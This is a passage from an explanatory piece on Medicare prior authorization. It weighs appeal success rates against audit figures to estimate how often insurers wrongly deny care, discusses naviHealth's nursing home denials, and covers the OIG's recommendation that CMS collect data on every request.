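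AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026) explains that patients who appeal tend to have stronger cases, so the success rate of appeals probably overstates how often the other refusals were wrong. But some patients with good cases never appeal because they are too ill or do not know that they can. A reversal also does not always mean that the reviewer made a mistake, since the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later.

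A random sample of refusals gives a better estimate. AcademyHealth cites a 2022 audit in which the health department's inspector general found that 13% of the refusals it reviewed had met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, 130 of the 1,000 refusals would be wrong, compared with 807 if the success rate of appeals applied to them all. Even 13% is a serious problem, because insurers issued 4.1 million refusals in 2024, and more than 500,000 of them were wrong if that rate still held.

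Neither figure includes patients whose doctors never asked for approval because they expected a refusal or had no time for the paperwork. AcademyHealth considers this the main way prior authorization reduces care, and since no request was made, there is no refusal to appeal or audit.

Appeal success rates also vary too much to reflect one general error rate. Across the large insurers that KFF compared, the rates ranged from 51.0% to 95.5%. In traditional Medicare, 28.7% of appeals succeeded in 2022. For private Medicare plans, patients won 43% of appeals over inpatient rehabilitation and 36% over long-term hospital care, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*.

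Appeals succeeded far more often when they concerned nursing home admissions. The inspector general's June 2026 report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, examined 19 insurers' decisions about admission to skilled nursing homes in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of refusals and won 95% of those appeals. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth handled half of all the requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that did their own reviews. When its refusals were appealed, insurers reversed 97% of them. Like the Senate's refusal rates, these figures do not measure the effect of the staff target.

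Figures like these can also be evidence about an objective. If patients appeal 18% of refusals and win 95% of those appeals, about 83% of refusals still stand. An insurer that cared only about its own spending could therefore save money by issuing refusals that it would nearly always reverse on appeal. The pattern does not prove that any insurer planned this, because incomplete paperwork could explain much of it. But roughly four in five appeals across all private Medicare plans have succeeded every year since 2019, so insurers have had plenty of time to find out what was going wrong with the first decisions.

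A patient who wins an appeal gets her own care approved, but the insurer can still apply the same rule to the next patient. The HHS OIG report recommends that CMS regularly collect data on every request, including the type of service and the contractor that reviewed it. CMS could then look for suspicious patterns among all refusals, including those that nobody appealed.
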